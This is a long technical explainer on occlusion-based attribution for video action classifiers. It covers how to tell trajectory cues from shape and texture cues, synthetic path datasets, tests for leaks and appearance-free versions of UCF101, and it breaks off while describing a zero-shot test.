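# Occlusion-Based Attribution for Video Classifiers: Telling Motion Trajectory Cues from Appearance Cues

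## What occlusion measures and which cues a video classifier can use

Occlusion-based attribution identifies which parts of an input a trained classifier depends on. The experimenter hides one part, runs the classifier again and records how far its score falls. A large fall means the hidden part is important. Researchers first used the method on still images and later extended it to video, where the classifier is usually a neural network that labels a few seconds of footage as, for example, "drinking" or "kicking soccer ball". Occlusion needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any architecture.

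A video classifier can use motion as well as the appearance cues found in a still image. It can label a clip "kicking soccer ball" from the ball's motion, its round outline, or the green texture of the pitch. These cues tend to occur together in ordinary footage, so high accuracy does not show which of them the network depends on. This matters when conditions change, because a network that depends on grass will fail on an indoor game.

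### The clip, the class score and the drop

A colour clip is a block of numbers with T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, and three colour values per pixel. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022) uses clips cut to 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels for two of its networks, which is about 600,000 numbers per clip. For a clip x and a classifier f, the class score f(x) is the number that the classifier gives to one chosen class.

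That number comes in two forms. The last layer of the network produces an unbounded number for each class, the logit z. A function named softmax then turns the logits of all n classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

Logits and probabilities can give very different drops for the same occlusion. For example, a classifier might give three classes logits of 8, 2 and 2, so that the top class has a probability of 0.995. Hiding one patch lowers the top logit to 5, and hiding a second patch as well lowers it to 2. Each patch lowers the logit by 3, but the probability drops by 0.09 for the first patch and 0.58 for the second, only because of the order in which the experimenter hid them. If a patch instead lowers all three logits by 3, the top class's logit falls by 3 but its probability stays the same.

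In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) worked out the algebra behind both effects. They studied attribution from gradients (the slope of the score with respect to each input), but the same softmax algebra applies to occlusion. The slope of a class's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), about 0.005 at p = 0.995, so a confident classifier can lose a good deal of evidence before its probability changes much. A logit can even move in the opposite direction to its probability, as noted for language models in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026).

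How much this matters in practice varies. With language models, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked prompt tokens by their influence on an output token's logit and then on its probability. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. With image classifiers, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the gap narrows as the number of classes grows. Neither comparison covers video. Lerma and Lucas favor probabilities for most gradient methods, except those that fail when the probability saturates. For occlusion, it is safest to store the logits of every class, since all other versions of the score can be computed from them. One useful version, which *Every Component Is a Lookup* uses, subtracts the mean of all logits from the target logit. In the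 example above, this score drops by 2 for each patch and by 0 for the shared fall of all three logits.

With the score settled, occlusion is one subtraction:

importance of mask m = f(x) − f(x with m replaced by the fill)

The mask m marks the places and moments to hide, and the fill is what replaces them. In code, a mask is an array of zeros and ones, but conventions differ. Uchiyama and colleagues use 0 for hidden pixels and 1 for visible ones. A positive result means that the hidden part supported the class, while a negative result means that hiding the part raised the score, so it had been evidence for something else. Some methods discard negative values. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) did so in *REVEX*, a framework for removal-based explanation of video, to compare ten methods on the same terms. Repeating the subtraction with the mask in many positions gives an attribution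 map, which has a value for each place and moment in the clip.

Occlusion-based attribution comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. To test whether an image classifier was locating the object or only using its surroundings, they slid a grey square over the picture and mapped the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but left its ball in view, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's last convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but occlusion, which measures the output directly, showed that the output was most sensitive to the wheel.

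The score can also drop when the occluded region is unimportant, because the training data contains no clips with grey holes. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, note that one then cannot tell whether the score fell because the region mattered or because the whole input had become unlike the training data. The second cause is called distribution shift, and its size depends on what fills the occluded region.

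### Three cues in one moving disc

In a hypothetical class of videos, every clip has 16 frames and shows the same disc moving against a plain grey background. The disc is 20 pixels across and covered in a fine black-and-white checkerboard. It starts at the top of the frame and moves clockwise once around a circle with a radius of 30 pixels, without spinning. A classifier could therefore reach the correct label in any of three ways.

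A trajectory cue is information in the object's path across frames, which no single frame contains. A classifier that uses it responds to the clockwise circling, whatever object is circling. Appearance cues are available in a single frame and come in two kinds. A shape cue is an object's outline or form, here the roundness of the disc. A pixel-level pattern is a texture, colour, noise or other local regularity that does not depend on an outline, here the checkerboard. The table gives the score each kind of classifier would produce, in the ideal case, after a change to the clip.

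| Change to the clip | Trajectory classifier | Shape classifier | Pixel-pattern classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkered square on the same path | holds | falls | holds |
| Plain white disc on the same path | holds | holds | falls |
| Checkered disc that stands still | falls | holds | holds |
| Checkered disc that circles anticlockwise | falls | holds | holds |
| Grey cover over the disc in every frame | falls | falls | falls |
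| Grey cover over empty background | holds | holds | holds |

Real networks mix these cues, and a clip often offers the same answer through several of them at once.

The distinction between single-frame and multi-frame information follows *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022), which defines static information as what arises from single frames and dynamic information as what arises from considering several. Dynamic information includes more than trajectory. If the checkerboard also covered the background, the disc would be invisible in any single frame, and its round outline would appear only when it moved. A classifier that used this outline would need several frames but would not be using the disc's path. This case is rare in ordinary footage, but it can mislead someone who treats every effect of motion as evidence of trajectory.

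### Why a map of the disc fits all three classifiers

The last two rows of the table show Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion test applied to video, and the results are the same for every classifier. The score falls when the disc is covered but not when the background is covered. The resulting attribution map has a bright ring where the disc has been, or, if the map has a value for each frame, a bright spot that moves with the disc. This moving spot does not show that the network tracks the disc's motion, because the shape classifier and the pixel-pattern classifier produce it too. The outline and the checkerboard they rely on move with the disc, so masking the disc's pixels removes information about both its appearance and its path.

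Other kinds of attribution share the problem. *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* (2019) raised it for maps that trace a decision back through the layers of a network. Viewed as a series of images, such a map does not show whether a region mattered for its shape and colour or for its relation to similar areas in neighbouring frames. *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (2020) filtered several standard kinds of map to keep only the component that changes over time. The filtered maps generally indicated that motion played a small part in the decisions of the network it studied, which the unfiltered maps did not show. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) still described merging appearance and temporal dynamics into a single map as typical of the field.

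A finer mask would not help, because a trajectory is a relation between frames and isn't located at any single pixel. The pixel at the top of the circle shows checkerboard in frame 1 but plain grey in frame 5, when the disc has reached the right-hand side. *Keeping Your Eye on the Ball* (Patrick, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) introduces a network based on this observation: what appears at one location may be unrelated to what appears there a few frames later, so a path has to link different locations at different times. In the disc clip, "clockwise" means that the disc's centre advances by 22.5 degrees each frame. Blanking out frame 5 still leaves the advance from frame 4 to frame 6, which gives the direction.

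The anticlockwise clip contains the same 16 frames as the clockwise clip, in a different order. A classifier that scored each frame separately and averaged the results would give the two clips identical scores, however well it recognised discs. The clips differ only in frame order, so no single frame, or region of a frame, can distinguish the two classes. To test whether a classifier uses that order, an experimenter has to disrupt it while leaving the contents of the frames unchanged.

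### Optical flow and freezing

Optical flow is an estimate of how far each pixel moves horizontally and vertically from one frame to the next. In the disc clip, the flow is close to 12 pixels per frame inside the disc and zero on the background, and its direction turns as the disc goes round. Flow covers one pair of frames at a time, so recovering a whole path requires chaining the displacements from frame to frame. Uchiyama and colleagues do this to carry a mask along with a moving object. Flow estimates are unreliable in areas without clear edges, so the checkerboard disc is easier to follow than a plain white disc on the same path would be.

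Freezing replaces frames with copies of another frame, so that motion stops while appearance stays. Put copies of frame 1 in place of frames 2 to 16 and the disc sits at the top of the picture for the whole clip, as round and as checkered as before. The occlusion formula still applies, with later frames as the mask and the copied frame as the fill:

drop from freezing = f(x) − f(x with every frame replaced by frame 1)

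For the disc, this drop is large if the classifier uses the trajectory and near zero if it uses the outline or the checkerboard. A grey cover did not separate these cases. Freezing cannot distinguish use of the outline from use of the checkerboard, which requires changing the object itself, as in the first two rows of the table. Freezing is also subject to distribution shift, since a perfectly still clip may be as unlike the training data as a clip with a hole in it. In a partial version of freezing, Vasu and colleagues replace frames with the nearest frame to find which moments contain the temporal evidence.

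### Deletion and insertion AUC

Papers on attribution usually evaluate their maps with two metrics, deletion and insertion, which *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced for images. Deletion removes the parts of the input from most to least important, according to the map, and records the class probability after each step. If the map is right, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve (AUC) is small. Insertion starts with everything removed and restores the parts in the same order, so if the map is right, the probability rises quickly and the AUC is large. Both areas lie between 0 and 1.

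The following curves, with invented scores, have five steps of 20% each.

| Share removed or restored | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ranked by a good map | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.265 |
| Deletion, in random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.515 |
| Insertion, ranked by a good map | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.665 |

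The deletion AUC of the good map is the sum of five pieces, one for each step. Each piece is the average of the scores at the two ends of the step, multiplied by the step width, 0.2. The pieces are 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14, 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07, 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.015 and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which add up to 0.265. Real evaluations use more steps (Uchiyama and colleagues use 28), but the arithmetic is the same.

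Deletion and insertion often disagree. Uchiyama and colleagues compared SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, with their own moving masks on a 3D convolutional network and the UCF101 dataset. SmoothGrad was clearly better on deletion, with an AUC of 0.058 against 0.158, but clearly worse on insertion, at 0.357 against 0.646. They attribute this to SmoothGrad marking small scattered spots, which suits deletion, while insertion gives better scores to maps that mark whole connected regions. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it begins at the real input and stays near it for a while, whereas insertion begins at an arbitrary blank far from anything real. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the fill differs. Petsiuk and colleagues deleted to a constant value and inserted into a blurred picture, while Gaya-Morey and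 colleagues used blur for both.

Neither AUC shows which cue a classifier uses. A map that ranks the disc's pixels first will do well on deletion whether the classifier relies on trajectory, shape or pixel pattern, because each classifier's score drops sharply as soon as the disc is removed.

### Datasets and model families

Five collections of real footage recur in this field. UCF101 holds 13,320 YouTube videos in 101 classes of human action, from sports to playing instruments. Kinetics is a larger collection of the same kind. Its 400-class version has 306,245 videos, and another version has 700 classes. Something-Something V2 has more than 200,000 short videos in 174 classes, with similar objects and backgrounds across classes, so a classifier has to use movement to tell the classes apart. Diving48 consists of competition dives in 48 classes that differ in take-off, somersaults, twists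 and body position. EPIC-Kitchens shows daily kitchen work from the cook's viewpoint, and its action labels pair a verb with a noun.

Motion helps a classifier much more on Something-Something V2 than on Kinetics-400. When Patrick and colleagues gave a model only one frame of each clip, its accuracy fell by 39% on Something-Something V2 but by only 7% on Kinetics-400. A network trained on Kinetics can therefore score well with little use of motion, and a finding about its cues may not hold for the same architecture trained on Something-Something V2.

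Video classifiers fall into three families. A 3D convolutional network, such as R3D, R(2+1)D or SlowFast, slides small cubes of weights over the stacked frames, so each filter covers a small area of the picture across a few frames. A recurrent network reads the frames in order and carries a running summary from each to the next. A transformer cuts the clip into patches and computes how much weight each patch should give to the others. TimeSformer does this separately for space and time, and the network of Patrick and colleagues pools information along estimated motion paths. All three kinds of network can represent a trajectory, but that does not show that a given trained network does.

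Video classifiers differ in how many frames they take in. In tests by Gaya-Morey and colleagues, TimeSformer received 8 frames per clip and two convolutional networks received 80. An experimenter should mask or freeze the frames that reach the network, because changing a frame that the sampling step skips cannot affect the score.

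## Building synthetic clips in which only the path identifies the class

An object's path, outline and texture are linked in ordinary footage, but an experimenter who generates the clips can vary them independently. In a controlled dataset where the path sets the label and everything else varies at random, a network can beat chance only by using the path.

### The recipe

1. Choose the path classes. A circle and a line differ in the figure that the object traces. A clockwise and an anticlockwise circle differ only in frame order.
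2. For every clip, draw the object, its size, its speed, its starting point and the background at random, from the same ranges whatever the class.
3. Balance the set. Each class needs the same number of clips, and each object and background should appear equally often in every class.
4. Keep some objects and backgrounds out of training and use them only in test clips, so that familiarity with particular training pictures cannot raise the test score.
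5. Save the settings of every clip, including the object's position in each frame, which any later mask will need.

Step 2 is difficult because the settings are geometrically linked. At 3 pixels per frame, an object travels 57 pixels in a 20-frame clip. If it travels in a straight line, its path is 57 pixels long from end to end, but a full circle of the same length is only 18 pixels across, so a network could separate the two by extent alone. Using a wide range of speeds makes the extents overlap, since a circle traced at about 9 pixels per frame is as wide as the line. Discarding paths that leave the frame creates another link, because long lines fit only if they start near an edge, while small circles fit almost anywhere. A small classifier that receives only the saved size, speed, starting point, object and background of each clip provides a quick check for such links, as it should predict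 the class no better than chance.

Abdullah, Claypoole and colleagues (2025), in *Punching Bag vs. Punching Person*, followed much of this recipe when they built Syn-TA, a set of 10,000 rendered clips of cubes, spheres and other simple objects. Its 20 broad motion classes divide into 100 narrower ones, each with 60 training and 40 test clips. Object shape, colour and camera position vary at random, and the set's two halves share no background images or object shapes. Abdullah and colleagues trained 13 networks on each half separately and tested them on both. The accuracy of X3D, a 3D convolutional network, averaged 93.7% on the half it had trained on and 58.5% on the other, and SlowFast's fell from 89.3% to 46.9%. However, the halves also contain different versions of each motion, so these drops combine the effects of unfamiliar objects and backgrounds with those of unfamiliar paths. Testing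 on new objects that follow the old paths would separate these effects.

### The Temporal Shape dataset

*Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (Broomé, Pokropek and colleagues, 2021) introduced a much simpler dataset, Temporal Shape, in which one small object moves along a path. The five classes are circular, linear, arc-shaped, spiral and rectangular paths. Each clip has 20 grey frames of 64 by 64 pixels. Starting position, starting angle, direction, size and speed vary within each class, and the object's appearance is not correlated with the class. The dataset has four versions, or domains, which share the task but differ in appearance.

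| Domain | Moving object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 2Dot | Square dot, 2 pixels wide | Black |
| 5Dot | Square dot, 5 pixels wide | Black |
| MNIST | Handwritten digit from the MNIST collection | Black |
| MNIST-bg | Handwritten digit from the MNIST collection | Perlin noise, a cloud-like random pattern of varying grain |

The experiments use 4,000 clips for training and 1,000 for validation. Broomé, Pokropek and colleagues also supply the generator in their public code repository, *Temporal Shape dataset*. The generator's options set the number of clips, the type and size of the object, and whether the background has texture, so one command produces a new variant.

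Random settings sometimes produce the same clip twice. If a class has K equally likely variations and the training set holds N clips of that class, roughly N/K of the validation clips will have an exact copy in training. The spiral class in 2Dot has at least 7,200 variations, and about 800 of the training clips are spirals. Broomé and colleagues therefore estimate that up to 22 of the 200 validation spirals (11%) are copies. The other four classes have more than 30,000 variations each, which gives about 5 copies at most per class. They accept this as noise, but anyone generating a new set can easily compare the clips and drop the duplicates.

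### Three architectures on the same five paths

Broomé and colleagues used the dataset to test whether the way a network links frames affects how well it performs on a new domain. They compared a 3D convolutional network, a TimeSformer and a ConvLSTM, a recurrent network whose running summary keeps the layout of the picture. They trained each three-layer model from scratch, without data augmentation, at ten sizes from 1 to 48 hidden units per layer (the TimeSformer code accepts only even numbers, so it skipped 1, 3 and 5). They used five random seeds per size, for 50 runs per model and domain. Training lasted up to 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, but stopped after 10 epochs without improvement. The TimeSformer needed more time, so its limits were 300 epochs in total and 100 without improvement.

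From each run they kept the version that did best on validation clips from its own training domain, then tested it on the other three domains. Their main measure is the robustness ratio:

robustness ratio = accuracy on the new domain / best validation accuracy on the training domain

Dividing a network's MNIST accuracy by its 2Dot accuracy should give a ratio near 1 if the network follows the path regardless of appearance. A network that scores 90% on 2Dot and 45% on MNIST has a ratio of 0.5. The ratio overstates the performance of weak networks, because guessing among five classes gives 20% accuracy. A network that scores 40% on 2Dot and can only guess on MNIST also has a ratio of 0.5. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies before dividing corrects for guessing, and the first network then scores 0.36 and the second scores 0.

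In one direction, the networks were trained on 2Dot, the domain with the least texture, and tested on more textured domains. The 3D convolutional network generally had the highest validation accuracy, but the ConvLSTM generally had the higher robustness ratio and lost less accuracy as texture increased. On 5Dot, larger 3D convolutional networks and TimeSformers had better ratios, while the ConvLSTM's ratio declined slightly with size. On MNIST, the upward trend with size stopped. On MNIST-bg, the ratios of all three architectures fell very low as the networks grew.

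When the models were instead trained on MNIST-bg and tested on the cleaner domains, the TimeSformer was the most robust. Broomé and colleagues suggest that its size let it learn to ignore the noise. At 48 units per layer, it has about 9 million parameters, compared with 433,000 for the ConvLSTM and 157,000 for the 3D convolutional network. A TimeSformer with a single attention head per layer has 153,000 parameters, but its smaller sizes barely exceeded chance even on validation clips. Overall, models trained on MNIST-bg also lost more accuracy than models trained on 2Dot.

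The paper concludes that recurrent networks generalise better across domains. On Temporal Shape, this holds when the models are trained on 2Dot, but the ranking changed with the training domain, so it is not a fixed property of the architectures. Broomé and colleagues also caution that they trained the TimeSformer without its usual pre-training and heavy augmentation, which left it well below its published accuracy on real footage. They leave the effect of pre-training to later work. A low score for a small transformer trained from scratch is therefore weak evidence about the commonly used pre-trained transformers.

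A network that does well on 2Dot but badly on MNIST-bg still used the path to classify the 2Dot clips. Every class in 2Dot contains the same dot on the same black background, so appearance could not have identified the class during training. Accuracy fell on MNIST-bg because the network's way of finding the path worked only for small bright dots on black. Using a trajectory cue is separate from tolerating new appearances, and accuracy on 2Dot, the training domain, is the relevant evidence of whether a network uses the cue.

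### Counterpart sets and conflict clips

The same generator can make sets in which only shape or only texture identifies the class. In the shape set, each class has its own outline, such as a triangle or a star, while path and texture vary at random. In the texture set, each class has its own surface pattern, while path and outline vary at random. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions of both cues for still images, which also apply to a moving object. Texture is a pattern that repeats consistently within patches of various sizes, and shape is a geometric structure that does not repeat, including the silhouette and distinctive parts inside it. Handwritten digits work as shapes, but their strokes are too thin to show a texture, so filled outlines on a larger frame are a better choice.

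| Set | Path | Outline | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | Class | Random | Random |
| Shape only | Random | Class | Random |
| Texture only | Random | Random | Class |
| Agreement | Class A | Class A | Class A |
| Conflict | Class A | Class B | Class C |

A conflict clip pairs the path of one class with the object of another. It is informative only for a classifier that trained on clips where both cues predicted the class. In the path-only set, objects don't predict the class, so no object can conflict with a path. The training clips therefore come from the agreement set, in which, for example, a striped triangle traces every circle and a checkered star traces every line. A conflict clip could then show a striped triangle moving in a straight line. The label "circle" would indicate use of the object, and "line" would indicate use of the path. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*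 (2021) uses this design for still images, with a training set in which colour, shape and scale predict the class equally well and test images that combine them in new ways.

To score a classifier, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends labelling the same conflict set once by each cue and computing the accuracy under each labelling. Suppose there are five classes, and the path, shape and texture in each clip always indicate three different ones. That gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations, or 600 clips at ten per combination. If a classifier assigns 420 clips to the path's class, 90 to the shape's, 30 to the texture's and 60 to the other two classes, its accuracy is 70% by path, 15% by shape and 5% by texture. According to the textbook, accuracy should be near random guessing for a cue that the classifier does not use. That holds when the cues vary independently and sometimes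 match by chance. In this set they never match, so a classifier that relied only on the path would score 0% by shape. A score of 20% by shape, the rate for random guessing, would be a sign that something other than the path had an influence.

The two cues need not agree in every training clip. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), which studies objects and textures in still images, gives each training image the matching texture with probability p and otherwise a texture from another class. It reports the shares of conflict images labelled by object and by texture, as well as results on images where one cue is weak or absent. With moving objects, lowering p step by step shows how reliable the object has to be before a classifier relies on it rather than the path.

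Kim and colleagues found several faults in the best-known image benchmark of this type, which a video version could easily repeat. The benchmark uses style transfer to combine the shape of one class with the texture of another in 1,280 images. Traces of shape survived in the textures, and one cue often overwhelmed the other. When all their labels were allowed as answers, convolutional networks matched the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. Those figures rose to 46% and 63% on new images that Kim and colleagues built to show each cue clearly. The usual score, shape answers divided by the total of shape and texture answers, hides such problems because accuracies of 8% and 2% give the same score as 80% and 20%. For conflict clips, it is therefore better to report the accuracy for each cue and the share of clips on which the answers match no cue. Training one network on each single-cue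 set first also shows whether it can learn all three cues about equally well.

Conflict clips show which cue a classifier prefers, but one that prefers appearance may still be able to learn the path. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that networks learn simpler cues first, and an object's appearance is often simpler than its path. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) found a similar effect in networks that recognise people by how they move. Networks trained on silhouettes reliably learned how a person moves, while networks trained on full appearance often did not. If a classifier labels conflict clips by object rather than path, training a second copy on the path-only set will show whether the architecture can learn the path.

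### Testing for leaks

A leak is any way to predict the class without the cue the experimenter intended. The most direct test for a leak is to train a deliberately limited classifier on the same clips. If an image classifier trained on single frames exceeds chance, the frames themselves contain some class information. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* ran this test on its own clips and found that one starting frame was enough to support recognition. Treating all frames as separate stills closed much of the gap to the video networks.

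Chance-level results need a margin for sampling error. For example, with five classes and 500 test clips, the standard error of a guessing classifier's accuracy is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. An accuracy between 16.5% and 23.5% is therefore compatible with guessing.

Temporal Shape should come close to passing the single-frame test, but it fails a test in which an image classifier is trained on the pixel-by-pixel average of each clip's 20 frames. When a 2-pixel dot traces a circle on black, the average contains up to 20 faint dots arranged in a circle, each at one twentieth of full brightness. Once the brightness is rescaled, distinguishing that image from the average for a line or a rectangle is an ordinary task for an image classifier. A moving digit leaves a thicker, more smeared trace, but the shape of the path is still visible.

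A network can therefore solve Temporal Shape by adding the frames together and recognising the drawn figure, without using their order. The figure still counts as a trajectory cue, since no single frame contains it. But high accuracy on the dataset shows only that a network combines frames, not that it is sensitive to their order.

*Concepts in Motion* (2025) uses a very similar dataset, made of sequences of feature vectors instead of pictures. Its five classes are rising, falling, U-shaped, inverted-U and oscillating sequences. The video model scored 87.0% with the frames in order and 21.1% with them shuffled, close to the 20% chance level. A baseline that collapsed all the frames into one vector scored 35.5%. *Concepts in Motion* takes this as confirmation that methods without temporal modelling cannot solve the task, but 35.5% is well above chance, so the single vector still contained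 some class information.

The shuffled score of 21.1% does not contradict this, because it comes from a model trained on ordered frames. It shows that this model depended on order, not that every model must. *Are you Struggling?* (2024), a study of people assembling objects on video, tests both questions by running networks in three conditions: ordered frames throughout, shuffled frames at test only, and shuffled frames in both training and testing. The third condition is the one that matters for a leak test, because it measures the best a model can do without frame order. It also detects leaks that averaging hides, such as when overlapping copies of a large object obscure the trace.

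Shuffling was used earlier to select classes rather than to test networks. *Only Time Can Tell* (2019) shuffled the frames of real videos and kept the action classes that could no longer be recognised. It did not use an algorithm to select the classes, to avoid biasing the result.

### Adding the need for order

A classifier needs frame order to tell left-to-right from right-to-left movement, or clockwise from anticlockwise, because each clip is the other played backwards and the two have identical frame averages. If every clip appears together with its reversal, a classifier given only the averages must assign both the same label, so it gets one of each pair right and scores exactly 50%.

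The position of the object can still leak. An object that is about to move right has to start far enough from the right-hand edge. Suppose its centre has w pixels of room and travels d pixels, where d is at most half of w, and the starting point is uniform over all positions that fit. Rightward clips then start between 0 and w − d, and leftward clips start between d and w. The best possible accuracy from the first frame alone is

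w / [2(w − d)]

With 64 pixels of room and 24 pixels of travel, a classifier can guess the direction from the first frame alone with 80% accuracy, even though the averages for the two directions match perfectly. With 4 pixels of travel, the accuracy is 53%. A classifier trained on randomly chosen frames would miss this leak because the two directions share the same frames overall, so the single-frame test should also be run on the first and last frames separately.

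Using clockwise and anticlockwise circles as the two classes avoids the problem. If the starting angle is random, the object is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle in any frame, whichever direction it moves. The table below compares the highest accuracy possible with each kind of information, with 64 pixels of room and 24 pixels of travel for the straight paths.

| Classes | Chance | First frame only | Averaged frames | Ordered frames |
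|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five Temporal Shape paths | 20% | Near 20% if positions are well mixed | Far above 20% | Near 100% |
| Left, right, up, down | 25% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Left, right | 50% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Clockwise, anticlockwise circle | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The two-way tasks also differ in how much of the path a network must use. Any two neighbouring frames show whether an object is moving left or right, so a network can solve that task from local motion without representing a longer path. If a circle's centre varies from clip to clip, it takes at least three frames to tell whether the object is moving clockwise or anticlockwise, because two frames give only a direction of travel. Circles are therefore better suited to studying whole paths, as are longer figures whose order matters, such as inward and outward spirals.

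Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the four-way task in *Which Way Did It Move?* to test Video-LLMs, language models that answer questions about video. They crossed two kinds of object, drawn shapes and cut-out photographs, with two kinds of background, plain colour and natural scenes. They also randomised the start and end positions and tested on combinations that were absent from training, which reduces the position leak. On the simplest clips, most models scored close to chance (25%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 53.5%. A model that recognised only whether the movement was horizontal or vertical could score 50%, so 50% is a better baseline for Gemini's score than chance.

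In one of these models, LLaVA-Video-7B, a simple linear classifier could read the direction of motion from the vision component's output with 99.8% accuracy, while the model's own answers were right only 27.6% of the time. After training on the simplest clips, the model answered with 99.7% accuracy on new clips of the same kind, but for cut-out objects on natural backgrounds, its answers again trailed the internal signal by 12.1 points. A network that scores at chance on a path-only set may therefore still register motion, but the motion has no useful effect on the output, which is what occlusion measures.

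## Removing appearance or motion from real footage

Synthetic clips show whether a network can learn a path, but most classifiers that people want to test learned their classes from real footage. Such a classifier has no "circle" or "spiral" class, so testing it on Temporal Shape would require retraining, which changes the classifier being tested. Real footage also contains motion that a gliding dot lacks, such as bending limbs, several people moving at once, and camera pans. An experimenter can instead remove one cue from real clips that the classifier already labels correctly.

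Altering real footage gives less control than generating clips. A generator records where the object is in every frame, but in a real clip the experimenter has to estimate motion and outlines with other networks, and their errors end up in the altered clip. Appearance and motion are also hard to separate completely. Noise that moves the way a gymnast moved still shows the outline of her body, and blurring a swimming pool also blurs the splash. Finally, the altered clips look unlike the training clips, so accuracy can fall because of distribution shift alone.

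### Noise that moves like the original video

Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022), in *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, removed appearance from all 13,320 videos in UCF101. Each clip in their Appearance Free Dataset (AFD) shows random coloured noise that moves as the original video did. They made it in three steps:

1. Draw one frame of noise the size of the video, with a random colour at every pixel.
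2. Estimate the optical flow between each pair of neighbouring frames in the original video. They used RAFT, a neural network built for this task.
3. Shift the noise pixels by the first flow field to get the second noise frame, shift that frame by the next field, and continue to the end of the clip.

In the third step, pixels in a moving region overwrite whatever they cover. Values from the first noise frame fill any gap the region leaves behind, so the noise stays equally dense everywhere. Each pixel also has to move without being blended with its neighbours. Alternatives such as bilinear interpolation left artefacts that in the worst cases made the actor's outline visible in single frames.

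Ilic and colleagues checked AFD for appearance leaks by training ResNet50, an image classifier, on single frames. It reached 65.6% accuracy on the original videos, 29.4% on images of the optical flow, and 1.1% on AFD, where guessing among 101 classes gives 1.0%. Flow images have no texture, but they still reveal some appearance because they show the outline of whatever is moving.

AFD passes the single-frame test, but it does not hide shape from a network that compares frames. If the camera is still, the background noise stays fixed while the noise on the actor shifts, so the difference between two frames, taken in either order, shows where the actor is.

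Ilic and colleagues then trained 11 video architectures on the original videos and, separately, on AFD. Some architectures come in several versions, so there are 12 sets of results. Kinetics has no appearance-free version, so they did not pre-train on it, except for MViT, a transformer that learned very little without Kinetics weights. They also built a five-class subset, AFD5, from actions that ResNet50 tends to confuse in single frames: swings, lunges, push-ups, pull-ups and jumping jacks. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the networks.

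| Network or viewer | UCF101 | AFD | Five classes, original | AFD5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3D-M | 81.5 | 58.2 | 98.8 | 71.5 |
| SlowFast | 82.9 | 55.4 | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| Fast branch of SlowFast alone | 50.5 | 45.9 | 71.4 | 65.7 |
| I3D on optical flow | 54.5 | 44.4 | 74.4 | 59.7 |
| I3D | 67.8 | 43.3 | 95.6 | 55.1 |
| C2D | 77.4 | 42.6 | 84.5 | 69.0 |
| MViT | 82.9 | 39.8 | 95.1 | 22.2 |
| R(2+1)D | 68.2 | 28.9 | 80.6 | 67.9 |
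| Two streams, colour and flow | 85.7 | 73.9 | 99.4 | 90.8 |
| Ten people | – | – | 98.9 | 89.8 |

Accuracy fell by about 30 points on average. It fell least for the Fast branch, which takes in 32 frames but has few features for fine visual detail, and for the version of I3D that receives optical flow. C2D filters each frame separately and combines frames only by pooling, yet it nearly matched I3D, whose filters span several frames. Much of AFD can therefore be solved without frame order, so a good score on it is evidence that a model is sensitive to change between frames rather than to the direction of a path.

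The ten volunteers watched four labelled examples per class and then labelled 90 test clips, first in colour and later in noise. Each clip looped until they chose a label. Their errors on AFD5 came mostly from clips with sudden, fast camera movement. People reached 89.8%, so the noise clips evidently preserve enough motion to identify the actions, and a lack of motion information does not explain why the best existing network scored 18 points lower.

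Ilic and colleagues conclude that networks do not develop anything like optical flow on their own. Their evidence comes from the two-stream network in the table, which they built by combining an X3D that receives colour frames with another that receives RAFT flow. When both streams received colour frames instead, performance fell by 30.7 points on AFD and 10.6 on the original videos. The comparison somewhat favours the flow stream, because RAFT also supplied the motion used to make the noise clips.

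### Testing without any training on noise

Training on AFD measures what a network can learn from motion alone. A zero-shot test, in which the altered clips appear only at test time, is more relevant for a classifier trained only on ordinary video. Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, ran this test on 22 people and a range of networks with the same five actions.

They also addressed the fixed background with a new set, AFF5, which replaces the dense noise with 500 white dots on black. The dots follow the estimated flow, and each lasts eight frames before reappearing at a random place. This makes the background flicker, so the actor stands out less clearly.

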